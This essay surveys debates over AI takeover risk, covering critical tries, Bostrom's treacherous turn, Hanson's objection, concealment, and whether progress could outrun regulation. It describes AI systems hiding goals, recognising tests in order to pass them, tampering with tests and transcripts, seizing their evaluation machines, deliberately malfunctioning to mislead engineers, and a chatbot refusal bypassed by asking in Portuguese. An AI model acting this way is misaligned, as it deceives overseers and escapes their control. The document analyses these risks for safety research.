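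The book has a real example of a safeguard that failed in this way. In late 2022, companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. The models had learned to refuse a kind of English sentence, so the safeguard could fail without a jump in their abilities. However, a recipe for an illegal drug is very different from a plan to escape, and the companies could correct the failure once users had found it.

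Sable's story depends at least as much on competitors who will not stop as on the sixteen hours when nobody is watching. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that better monitoring might have led Galvanic to notice the change and stop the run, but they suggest that a rival with fewer safeguards would then have gone ahead.

### More than one shot?

In the original version of her review, Collier called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. After the MIRI researcher objected, she conceded that this was the most extreme way to put it and was not accurate. She now claims, more narrowly, that the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity between the first AI with general human ability and everything before it. Without one, she thinks, people will have more than one chance to get AI right, even if progress is fairly fast.

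The MIRI researcher agrees that slow progress would help, because people could learn from failures on weaker systems. But he doesn't count those failures as attempts at the real problem. If a weak AI tries to take over the world and fails, people gain useful information, but no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth that astronomers noticed too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it. Engineers know a great deal about spacecraft, and much of it would be relevant, but if the attempt failed, everyone would die.

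A critical try, in this sense, does not depend on a jump. If AI systems start out unable to take control and later become able to, there must be a first system that can, even if each is only slightly better than the last. But defining the term this way proves very little. Collier objects that an AI able to take over the world is, by definition, able to take over the world, and that nobody has shown that every misaligned superintelligence would be able to.

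Matthew Barnett, in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, expects successive waves of AI to take on more of the world's work and decisions, with no single release making the difference. He compares this to genetic engineering. If parents could make their children steadily cleverer and healthier, enhanced people would eventually hold most positions of power, but nobody could point to the birth of "the superhuman" who took over. Developers would have time to observe the faults of each system and fix them in the next, as they did with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile to users in 2023.

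If Barnett is right, no developer has to get any one release perfect, but his argument doesn't establish that people could still correct the process as a whole. One commenter replied that the point of no return may come long before the takeover, and that nothing would mark it. The commenter noted that stock markets had come to depend on AI within about five years, and that people were already citing this dependence to argue against restrictions. Each release might be easy to fix while the whole system became harder to stop. Another commenter asked how the well-behaved systems would keep ahead of the others once people could no longer supervise either. Barnett answered that he was relying on continual correction, not on the good systems winning a race, but continual correction requires that people still have the power to make corrections.

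### Would practice on weaker systems be enough?

Even if there is a critical try, people might be well prepared for it. How much they learn beforehand depends partly on whether misaligned systems act before they are strong enough to succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first release of a misaligned AI would have a 10 percent chance of seizing control if it tried, and that this chance would rise by 10 percentage points with each later release. Suppose also that people would learn how to solve the problem from the first failed attempt. If the first release tries immediately, it has a 90 percent chance of failing and teaching people the solution. If the AI waits until its chance of success is 90 percent, people have only a 10 percent chance of learning it. They have the same 10 percent chance if the AI's ability jumps straight from zero to that level, even if it tries as soon as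 it can. Smooth progress therefore protects people only if misaligned systems reveal themselves early.

Yudkowsky expects AIs to wait until they are sure they can act undetected. In 2021 he argued that an AI able to hide 95 percent of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, but one certain it could hide everything would act. A tiny gain in ability could therefore completely change an AI's behaviour. The MIRI researcher is less sure. He thinks the first AI that could win might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, because scheming would not have helped weaker ones, but he says it could equally be very similar to its predecessors.

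So far, AI systems have not waited to misbehave until developers could no longer respond. Christiano describes the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not seek full control or treat people as obstacles. This supports Collier and Barnett to some extent, since developers saw a serious failure while they could still respond.

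The lessons also have to work on the next system. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests for its code. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* pointed out that developers knew several 2025 models did this but could not fix it before releasing them. Collier thought companies could have solved the problem if they had made it a priority. But Christiano cites newer evidence that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and he does not think anyone can yet count on any of the proposed remedies.

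Small steps still make it easier to apply what people have learned from earlier systems to later ones. Suppose a method for controlling one generation of AI has a 95 percent chance of working on the next, and that these chances are independent. If the first system able to take over is one generation beyond the last one tested, the method has a 5 percent chance of failing. If a single jump covers twenty generations' worth of change, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

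But progress would continue after the first dangerous system. Every later generation could also take control if the method failed, so twenty more small steps would carry the same total risk of 64 percent if people never improved the method. Gradual progress would give them a chance to improve it between steps, perhaps with help from the AI systems that already behave as intended. How much they could improve it would depend on how long each generation lasted, and they would have far more time if twenty generations took twenty years rather than twenty months.

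### Near-certainty or a substantial chance?

Collier says she would have agreed with a book arguing that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She objects to the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds it. She argues only that there is a strong case that gradual progress might make people safe.

The MIRI researcher agrees with Collier that the book doesn't prove its conclusion is certain. Other commenters don't think it claims certainty. One took Yudkowsky and Soares to mean that catastrophe is obvious unless surprising new information turns up, and another stressed that they mean superintelligence built soon, not after long preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares are still far more confident than Collier, and that difference needs to be justified.

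A large jump would partly support the claim that failure is nearly certain. If the first dangerous system were so unlike its predecessors that people had learned nothing useful from working on them, developers would have to solve a hard problem without practice. Even then, failure would be nearly certain only if the problem were too hard to solve by luck or good theory. If training happened to give most systems acceptable goals, a developer could succeed on the critical try without knowing why.

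A hard enough problem could also justify near-certainty without a jump. The MIRI researcher thinks Yudkowsky would say that people would fail even after a decade of smooth progress, because they could make real advances and still fall short of what the problem requires. The book supports this view by contrasting the "deep capabilities" of AI with the "shallow tricks" that companies use to contain it. Collier replies that calling one side deep and the other shallow assumes the answer. The chatbots that answered in Portuguese show that some safeguards are shallow, but that doesn't mean all future ones will be.

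For a substantial chance of catastrophe, there only has to be a real possibility that what people learned from earlier systems will fail on a later one, at a point where they can't recover. That can happen even if progress is perfectly smooth, and some people who expected smooth progress are now very worried. Christiano, who made the best-known case for smooth progress, thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if developers took the quickest and easiest route to advanced AI. He hopes for better, but he considers the danger exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

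Christiano's estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes very rapid progress. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowing down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, so if such an AI then doubled it within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. We can therefore learn little from his estimate about how dangerous the same systems would be if they took twenty years to arrive. He worries about rapid progress, during which he expects that companies and governments would probably not notice they were losing control until it was too late.

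## Does the argument need anything to be hidden?

Christiano worries that companies and governments won't notice they are losing control. That could happen because a company keeps its progress secret or an AI deceives its developer, but people might also miss something that nobody had hidden.

### What could be hidden, and from whom?

| What is hidden | From whom | Which version of the argument needs it |
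|---|---|---|
| The project | Governments, rivals, the public | One in which outsiders would stop or copy the project if they knew of it |
| The system's abilities | Outsiders, and sometimes the developer | One in which somebody would call a halt at a known level of ability |
| The self-improvement | The developer | The old picture of a program that outgrows its makers overnight |
| The system's goals | The developer, and so everyone else | Most versions, unless the developer is reckless |

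A developer can keep an AI project secret only from outsiders. In 2014, a commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought a state could hide an AI project far more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. In the commenter's view, the state would need only some computers and a few researchers, whom it could move around to avoid detection, and it could campaign for a ban while secretly funding the work. Hiding a project is less plausible for today's most advanced models, which need very large data centres. Governments know which companies are building these models, though not always what those companies have achieved. Secrecy matters only if outsiders would act on what they learned, and Vinge thought they wouldn't.

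A company can hide a system's abilities from outsiders by not releasing it. The company itself may not know about some of those abilities, either because the system deliberately does badly on tests or because nobody has tested for them. This ignorance matters most if the company would have stopped had it known.

Self-improvement is hard to hide from a developer when it happens through training runs on the developer's own chips. In the story of Sable, the AI changes its own weights while nobody is watching, but the story would work almost as well if the engineers had made the same changes and misunderstood the result.

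Hidden goals matter more to the argument than hidden self-improvement. A developer that knew its system would try to seize control would presumably not deploy it, so most versions of the argument need the developer not to know. The developer could be unaware even if the system deceived no one, because developers cannot read a network's goals from its weights. But a developer that knew of the danger might deploy the system anyway for fear of losing to a rival, and in that case nothing would have to be hidden.

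### Covert preparation and the treacherous turn

*Superintelligence 8* summarises the four phases of Bostrom's takeover scenario. First, researchers build a seed AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work and causes an intelligence explosion. In the third phase, *covert preparation*, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

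The self-improvement comes before the covert phase, and the developer could have watched all of it with approval. The AI might benefit from hiding how capable it has become, but its plan can succeed without this as long as people misjudge its intentions.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom tells a story about how people might misjudge AI's safety. Driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a seed AI in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world. Its behaviour improves as they gradually raise its intelligence, and when the test results are as good as they could be, they let it out.

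In what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and pursues its own goals. The researchers in his story know that the AI is becoming more intelligent, because they are the ones improving it, but they are wrong about its goals.

An AI can turn against its operators without its goals changing. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, attributes the change in behaviour to a change in what the AI can do without being stopped. A weak agent gains from trading with others and has reason to appear friendly while its operators can still shut it down or alter its goals. Once it is strong enough, it can resist them and take what it wants by force.

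If this is right, passing a test is weaker evidence of good goals than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's new system has a 20 percent chance of having dangerous goals. A safe system passes the company's test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 30 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of dangerous goals to about 7 percent. If a dangerous system recognises the test half the time, and then passes as often as a safe one, a pass lowers the chance only to about 14 percent. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 20 percent, and repeating the test doesn't help.

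Bostrom also describes a turn that begins without deception. An AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money, and it does so sincerely. When it becomes more intelligent, it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The developers wrote the goal themselves but didn't foresee where it would lead. If the AI is already too strong for anyone to stop, it never has to hide anything. Otherwise it may conceal the new idea until it is that strong.

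In another of Bostrom's variants, the AI expects the programmers to replace it with a different design that has similar goals, so instead of trying to survive, it deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers examine the failure, believe they have learned something and trust the next system more. A developer that looked only for attempts to avoid being shut down would miss this strategy.

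All these cases require the developer to be mistaken about what the AI's goals are or what they imply, but only some require the AI to cause the mistake, and none requires hidden self-improvement.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks the owners of an AI system would find out if it were hiding something. His 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, describes a future in which many large organisations supply competing AI systems. They test and monitor these systems in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their products cause. He accepts that AI systems, like people, may act deceptively when they can get away with it, and writes that this is why organisations test for deception, try out unusual situations and watch more closely when circumstances change quickly.

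Robin Hanson's objection to foom, which *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* quotes on LessWrong, is that it needs too many unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was far faster than any earlier method and that worked across a very wide range of tasks and many orders of magnitude of gain. Advances that arrive in a few large pieces are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties would be rarer still. The AI would also have to turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals would have to change radically as it grew. Finally, its owners would have to miss these changes despite heavily testing and monitoring a powerful and very profitable system. Hanson put the probability of this scenario at much less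 than 1 percent.

A few years earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had argued from how often people cite each paper that academic progress is not lumpy in any field. He also argued that most innovation consists of many small things. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning.

A combination of rare properties is very rare only if the properties are largely independent. If one technology in ten had each of Hanson's three properties, independently of the others, one in a thousand would have all three. But a method that made an AI better at research in general would probably be both lumpy and broad, since the AI could use it to make progress in many fields. If half of all lumpy advances were also broad, one technology in two hundred would have all three properties.

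The secrecy condition also depends on speed. A project that could outgrow everyone else in a month, rather than a decade, would have to protect its method only for that month, which companies often manage. So a fast takeoff makes secrecy more likely, although Hanson could answer that a month-long takeoff is itself very improbable. His objection is still a good reason to think foom unlikely, even if he overstated how unlikely.

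The objection that a project couldn't keep its technology from rivals is weaker against routes to catastrophe that don't require one project to pull ahead. In a takeoff shared among a dozen companies, each company could still be wrong about the goals of its own systems.

A commenter on the LessWrong page also pointed out that the goals don't have to change, because the AI may be misaligned before it becomes more capable. Its owners would then have no radical change of goals to notice. Another commenter thought GPT-4 plainly had roughly the values its makers had chosen, at least compared with the raw model before its final training, and that it was possible but somewhat unlikely that this was all deception. The first commenter cited Soares's prediction that good behaviour will fail to carry over once systems work well in situations far beyond their training. Such a system would not have been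 hiding anything beforehand, because its earlier good behaviour would have been real.

Hanson is also less worried about hidden goals because he trusts what already restrains people and firms, mainly the fear of punishment and disapproval. Employers already depend on staff whose work they can't fully observe. Economists call what such staff can extract for themselves "agency rents", and Hanson expects AI systems to extract them too when their owners can't follow their work. He would handle this with incentives, as companies already do with human managers. He adds that the economic literature doesn't support the idea that these rents grow with the difference in intelligence between worker and employer.

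But that literature is about people, and people differ far less in ability than a person and a superintelligence would. Incentives also work only while someone can withhold a reward or impose a penalty, and the treacherous turn happens when nobody can. Hanson's proposal to extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, has the same limit. It could make companies more careful about failures after which someone could still sue. His argument is therefore a good reason to tolerate some uncertainty about the goals of AI systems that people can still restrain, but not to assume that people will always be able to restrain them.

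### Could the owners simply not know?

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies to an earlier post in which Hanson made a similar case. He expected the move to an AI economy to take roughly a decade, and he thought that was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. He wrote that testing could fail in a foom, either because the explosion was too fast or because the system had formed different intentions and hidden them.

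Hanson's critic mostly argued that a superintelligence could overcome any obstacle. For example, it could build its own productive economy regardless of the state of the human one. A commenter, apparently Hanson himself, objected that an AI becomes that intelligent only after it has outgrown the others, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

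Another commenter offered an explanation that depends on neither great speed nor hidden intentions. Developers don't reliably know what a model can do before training, during it or for some time afterwards. The commenter wrote that they had no good measure of the qualities that might make a model dangerous, and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when those qualities reached a certain level.

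Even a company that had such a mechanism might not be safe. In the commenter's example, the mechanism works and training stops. The company tests the unfinished model, which is noticeably better than the last one and seems fine apart from the usual faults. Managers may decide to resume training. If they work on safety first, an impatient employee could take the new design to a less cautious competitor.

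Hanson's apparent answer was that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers left in large numbers. The other commenter replied that software is still full of faults. Companies tend to catch the ones that visibly cost them money, such as errors in payment pages, and often miss the rest. A misaligned superintelligence would also have little reason to drive customers away before its takeover succeeded.

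People have overlooked serious dangers in plain view before. A third commenter recalled that during the Manhattan Project the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. In 2014, engineers found Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypted much of the internet's traffic. The flaw had been there for about two years, in code that anyone could read.

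The comment about developers' ignorance describes early 2023, when outside groups had only begun to test models for dangerous abilities. Such tests have since become routine at the largest companies, which should reduce the problem. They cannot remove it, because when a model fails a task, its developer doesn't know whether another prompt, better tools or a little more training would have changed the result.

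Goals are harder to test for than abilities, because a system with bad goals may have good reasons to behave well. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that even if research makes AI safer, people may find it hard to tell. The argument for AI risk can therefore rely on people's ignorance instead of concealment, though this is more convincing for a system's goals than for its abilities.

### Tests, written reasoning and internal use

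In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, reported that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and took fewer covert actions when they did. The researchers had trained models to be less deceptive, and they could not rule out that part of the apparent improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

The result doesn't establish that any model was waiting for a chance to seize power. A model could behave better in a test because it had learned what testers usually want, without any plan. But either way, the tests may make it look safer than it is. In the invented example above, the company would not know where it was between 7 and 20 percent.

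Hanson could fairly point out that the developer helped to find this problem. Part of the evidence came from the models' written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Researchers could read there that a model suspected it was being tested, so the model was not very good at hiding its suspicions.

This source of evidence may be getting worse. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee more generally. If researchers find fewer suspicious remarks in a new model's reasoning, the model may be more honest, or its reasoning may reveal less. Harder monitoring makes deliberate concealment easier to miss, though it doesn't mean that the model is concealing anything on purpose.

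There is also some evidence that AI agents have tried to hide what they did. Chan and colleagues note that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This is worrying, though investigators still reconstructed much of what happened.

Automating AI research could make oversight harder still. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the work, they lose both opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee others. A misaligned system that helped to train its successor might also "poison" it, in their word, by passing on a fault that the developers didn't know about, even if they could see every training run.

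Outsiders know much less than developers do, and governments can't rely on companies to inform them. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify which measurements companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare. A company can therefore follow every reporting rule and still leave a government largely unaware of what its best systems are doing.

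So Hanson was right that owners would test heavily, look for deception and find some of it. He was less right to expect that they would learn what they needed to know this way, because they have also found their tests and monitoring unreliable. None of this evidence involves an AI improving itself without its developer knowing.

### When would hiding make the difference?

Concealment is dangerous because it delays the first usable sign of trouble. Let *W* be the warning time without concealment, *R* the response time and *D* the delay that concealment causes. People respond too late if

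W − D < R.

If *R* is longer than *W*, people respond too late even when nothing is hidden. If *R* is shorter, concealment changes the outcome only when it lasts longer than the time to spare, *W* − *R*.

The faster AI progresses, the less time the danger has to stay hidden to leave people too little time to respond. Suppose they need a year. If they would otherwise have ten years' warning, roughly the length of Hanson's transition, someone would have to hide the danger for more than nine years, which is hard to imagine in an industry full of competitors and departing employees. If they would otherwise have 17 months' warning, a delay of a little over five months is enough, and a company could cause that just by not releasing a model.

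Each cause of the delay needs a different remedy. When a company keeps a result secret, its own staff know about it, so reporting rules, outside auditors or a whistleblower can reveal it. An AI that hides its goals is a harder case, because there may be no person who knows what they are.

A danger can also go unnoticed even when nobody hides it, as with the uranium or the flaw in the encryption software. Reporting rules don't help in these cases, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. People need better tests, better ways of understanding what goes on inside a model, and enough time to use them before the next model arrives.

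People have sometimes noticed a danger and not acted on it, as when developers released models in 2025 that they knew cheated on tasks. They may have judged correctly that the harm would be small. With a more capable system, a company could go ahead with a release despite a known danger because it feared a competitor or because nobody had the authority to stop it. More monitoring would not help in that case, because the company would already know about the danger.

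## Can progress that everyone sees outrun human response?

People who see a danger clearly and want to stop it can still be too late if events move faster than they can decide and act. AI Impacts' 2024 *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace and two colleagues, presents this as a separate argument with four steps.

1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
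2. The faster things change, the less people can control them, because people need time to make choices that are any better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

None of these steps involves a sudden jump or anything hidden. AI Impacts compares the situation to stopping a car, which travels some distance while the driver reacts and more while it brakes. At 120 km/h, a driver who takes a second and a half to react covers 50 metres before she starts braking. She will hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead at full speed, even if she sees it clearly and has perfect brakes.

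### Four kinds of speed

Grace and her colleagues distinguish four things that could be fast. AI systems could act much faster than the people they replace, as trading programs already do. Developers could produce new AI systems faster than anyone has produced technologies of similar importance. AI could invent other technologies, such as weapons, at an equally unusual pace. And technological change could transform society faster than it has in the past.

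These don't have to happen together. A bank could run today's models at machine speed for a decade without anyone improving them, and AI research could advance rapidly for a year inside a few companies while daily life hardly changed.

Fast action by AI systems and fast AI development call for different remedies. As an example of fast action, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour, and automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. Regulators could not have stepped in that quickly, but afterwards they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. This works for failures people have already seen. Fast development is the more difficult case because nobody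 has yet seen the failures of the next generation of AI, which makes it harder to design a circuit breaker for them.

### Time to notice, decide and act

Correction fails when

time to notice + time to decide + time to act > warning time.

If everyone sees a sign of danger as soon as it appears, almost no time is lost in noticing it, but deciding and acting can take as long as before. A legislature still has to agree on a law, and a regulator still has to hire inspectors. Public alarm may speed up this work, or it may slow it down by bringing in more people who want a say.

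In the earlier 17-month example, AI does all the research and each doubling of software quality takes about three quarters as long as the one before. Suppose all of this is public. A regulator starts work when the first doubling ends, at month 4.5, and needs twelve months to write a rule and bring it into force. By month 16.5, seven doublings are complete, and software quality is 64 times its level when the regulator began. At the old pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, it would have improved only about sixfold in those twelve months.

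A regulator that needed only six months would do much better. It would finish at about the end of the third doubling, when software was four times as good as when the regulator started. A regulator that needed twelve months but waited for the second doubling before starting would finish in month 20, when the formula no longer describes anything real.

These figures measure software quality, not danger. Quality can double because the same model runs on half as many chips, and a 64-fold saving in running costs does not make a takeover 64 times as likely. Some rules would also be less outdated than others by the end of the wait. A list of tests designed for one generation of models would probably be useless six doublings later. A limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which Chan and colleagues suggest policymakers consider, would not go out of date in the same way.

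People can also take time to notice things that nobody is hiding. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers working in parallel would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about a hundred million words a day, or around one ten-thousandth of that output. He expects that share to fall another hundredfold in four years as computing power grows. So even if a company opened every record to inspection, people might read almost none of them.

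People could oversee AI systems that do research without checking everything they do, just as auditors do not read every receipt. They could restrict what the systems are allowed to do, check samples of their work, and use other AI systems to monitor the rest. Lermen answers that the monitoring systems would have to be trustworthy, and alignment researchers are trying to solve the problem of how to build trustworthy systems. He adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once it has been right a few times.

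### Warning shots that come too late

A *warning shot* is a failure that alarms people without doing permanent damage. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, Carlsmith says that if very little time separated the first significant warning shots from highly capable AI agents that understand their own strategic position, researchers and decision-makers would have less time to use the evidence. The Hugging Face hack became public within days, but it will help only if developers change how they train and contain AI agents before much more capable ones arrive.

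Carlsmith calls this one of the worrying features of very rapid progress, although speed is not one of his premises.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate what a shortage of time might be like by imagining that all the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is one participant's judgement about one crisis, but the people in charge could see the danger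 they faced.

If everything ran ten times faster, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. Problems arise when some things don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, and institutions would struggle too. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required fifteen days' public notice.

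Faster progress could bring longer lives and great wealth much sooner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that it is worse overall. They claim only that human decisions would struggle to keep up, and that people should prepare for this beforehand. Preparation shortens response time because people make some of the decisions before the first sign of a problem appears.

### Would AI speed up the defence as well?

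Grace and her colleagues list the counterargument that AI could also help people notice dangers and respond to them. How much this helps depends on how much of the response AI can speed up. Suppose that eight of the regulator's twelve months go on analysis and drafting, which AI makes ten times faster, and four go on hearings and notice periods, which it cannot shorten. The response then takes 4.8 months, and software improves less than fourfold in that time instead of 64-fold over twelve months. If only four months go on analysis and drafting and eight on hearings and notice periods, the response takes 8.4 months and software improves more than eightfold.

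So AI assistance could make a large difference if governments use it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they will do so quickly. Procurement rules and privacy concerns may keep the best systems out of government offices. Politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty, and they may ignore advice they dislike. Some decisions will also arise before AI is good enough to help with them. Governments could remove some of these obstacles now, but negotiating a treaty can take years, and excellent advice might not speed it up much.

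Even if AI speeds up both threats and defences, it may not speed them up equally. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point to an encouraging precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. For years, free programs called fuzzers have found flaws in software on a scale no human could match, by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and made fuzzing a standard means of protection. After a flaw is found, though, somebody still has to install the repair, and many schools, hospitals and power grid operators are slow to do so.

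The imbalance is greater in biology. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer a vaccine. AI speeds up the work of factories and clinics much less than it speeds up design. Models that are capable in biology might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

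However, attackers also face physical delays before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology. The virus's advantage over the vaccine is therefore greatest after its release, when it can spread without further human effort. Better prevention could avoid much of the danger, but it has to be in place before the release.

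Defence against misaligned AI consists largely of research into how to align and monitor it. Lermen argues that automation will speed up this research less than it speeds up capabilities. Work on capabilities can rely on automatic checks of code and mathematics, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a model is honest. But Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. Success on one problem doesn't show that AI can also settle questions where people disagree about what a right answer would look like.

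### Would the rest of the world slow things down?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods can improve suddenly, but they expect the effects on society to take decades. Companies first have to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people.

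Narayanan and Kapoor say that this conclusion holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. If they are right, the regulator in the example has little to fear from 64-fold better software in a laboratory, since it would take years to matter anywhere else. Chan and colleagues partly agree. They accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could stop even superhuman AI from greatly accelerating other technologies, and that AI may surpass people in narrow fields long before it surpasses them generally.

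But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. Misaligned AI could also cause harm without spreading through the economy, because its developer uses it first. The Hugging Face hack did limited harm, but it began during testing, which fits poorly with the idea that risk comes mostly from deployment.

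A misaligned AI that wanted to take over would still have to act in the physical world, where it might need money, machines and human helpers. Gathering them could take months or years. This delay would give people more warning if they recognised what was happening, but it would not give them decades unless the AI had to wait for ordinary businesses to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, too, write on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that institutions will "have to react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". They favor a policy of resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, but they admit that this takes a great deal of ordinary policymaking, which they think the American government does poorly. They expect much more warning than Chan and colleagues do, but they are hardly more confident about how quickly institutions will respond.

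### How much do people steer anyway?

Another objection on AI Impacts' list is that deliberate planning may not have played a large part in civilisation's survival. People often get by without a plan, as prices change, firms copy what works, and habits adjust. If civilisation has survived this way, losing the ability to plan might not do much harm.

Deliberate choices seem to have mattered in at least some cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo after the captain wrongly concluded that war had begun. Muddling through also takes time, because firms and governments have to make mistakes before they can learn from them. And when people muddle through, the result still comes from their combined choices as customers, workers and voters. If AI systems made most of those choices, an unplanned outcome would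 reflect the AI systems' goals.

It is also unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that technology has long helped people to improve technology, and that such feedback can be fast or slow. She thinks anyone who is confident of disaster needs evidence that this loop is fast. There is more evidence now than in 2022. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of AI development, and METR estimates that this pace has only doubled at Anthropic in the past year.

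### Would the same argument apply to other technologies?

If speed alone made a technology an existential danger, people should have had the same worry about many earlier technologies. The early internet, for example, changed faster than the law did. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that viral malware briefly gave attackers an advantage, and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders were too slow to prevent billions of dollars in damage, but they were able to catch up afterward because society was still functioning.

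Step four of the argument from speed claims that a future in which people have no continuing say will probably be bad. That is plausible if the systems in charge have goals that conflict with human ones. But if they share human goals, people might do quite well without taking part in every decision, as passengers do in an aeroplane. So the argument from speed cannot replace the argument about misaligned goals.

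Grace raises a related objection, that the whole case for AI risk would apply equally to corporations. But corporations, like Hanson's firms and nations, depend on people. They also grow over years, which usually gives courts and rivals time to restrain them. An AI population that outgrew its overseers within a year would not allow that time.

Grace and her colleagues also argue that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. This counts against inferring near-certain doom from the pace of progress. It counts less against claiming a substantial chance of doom, but that claim also needs more support than the fact that AI is improving quickly.

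### From "too fast to regulate" to "catastrophic"

Makers of phone apps often release new versions every few weeks, much faster than any regulator could examine them, and nobody expects this to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki call it *control lag* when important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond adequately. They stress that a lag does not by itself mean safeguards have failed. Existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or its developer may wait until the response is ready.

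To get from a lag to a catastrophe, one has to add several premises.

- Existing safeguards do not cover what the new systems can do.
- Developers go ahead anyway, and nobody makes them wait.
- Some of the systems are misaligned, or people who intend harm control them, and the systems are capable enough to do damage on a global scale.
- The damage spreads before anyone can contain it, even with the help of other AI systems.
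- People cannot recover afterwards.

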